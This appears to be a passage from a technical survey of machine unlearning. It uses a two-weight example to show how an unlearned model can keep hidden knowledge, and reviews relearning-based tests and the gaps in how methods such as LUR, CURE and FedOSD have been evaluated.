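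The remaining failure is that the model still contains knowledge it no longer shows. A gradient describes only how the loss changes near the current weights. For example, a model might output the product of two weights, $p$ and $q$, and have a loss of $\tfrac12(pq-5)^2$ on a forgotten example. Unlearning could set $p$ to zero and leave $q$ at 5, while a model that never learned the example might have $p = q = 0.1$. Their outputs are 0 and 0.01, so their losses are almost identical. If the retain loss depends only on other weights, neither model has any gradient conflict.

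One training step on the example at a learning rate of 0.04 distinguishes the two models. In the unlearned model, $p$ jumps from 0 to 1 and the output returns to exactly 5, because the model had kept almost everything it needed to produce that output. In the other model, the output rises only to 0.014.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing a behavior, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to the retrained model. None of the groups of methods they survey achieves true forgetting. They also conclude that benchmarks such as TOFU, WMDP and MUSE measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

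### Whether the knowledge comes back

Further training is a practical test for hidden knowledge. It is also realistic, because many owners fine-tune their models for a new purpose after unlearning.

Some return of accuracy is legitimate, because new training data can improve general skills. The proper control is therefore to fine-tune the retrained model on the same data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses this comparison to define benign relearning. Ideally, harmless fine-tuning does not make the retrained model produce the forgotten content. The paper identifies similar sentence structure as a cause of relearning, so a test that uses only data on similar topics could miss the problem.

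*Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning sharply lowered an image classifier's accuracy on the forgotten classes, but accuracy rose again when the model then learned new classes. The proposed explanation is that learning changed the early layers, so the changes that unlearning had made in later layers no longer worked. Learning the new classes first avoided this problem, and unlearning then lowered accuracy on the forgotten classes from about 80 percent to zero, though this order helps only if the model isn't trained again.

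*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) applies the test to three language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. After unlearning, the models are trained on the retain set again, and the test measures how much forgotten knowledge they show before and after this retraining. The test also includes direct, indirect and reversed questions about the same fact and counts the worst case, since a model can fail one phrasing and still answer another.

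Another measure is how long the model takes to relearn the forget set, which *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses to judge unlearning. This time depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its value. In the two-weight example, the losses were almost equal but the relearning speeds were very different. A damaged model may also relearn slowly, so the test should include an unrelated task to check that the model can still learn at a normal rate.

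Corrected methods have had little testing of this kind. The closest result is for FedOSD, whose projection prevented most of a backdoor's return while the other clients continued training. But the projection was active throughout that training, so the result doesn't show what happens after it stops. Patel and Qiu evaluated LUR on accuracy, membership inference and image quality, and CURE was evaluated on recommendation quality, similarity to the retrained model and run time. Neither evaluation includes later fine-tuning, and there seems to be no such result for UFG or HAMU-Q either. LUR would be especially interesting to test because it already optimizes for forgetting that survives one fine-tuning step, but it's unknown whether that forgetting would survive many more.
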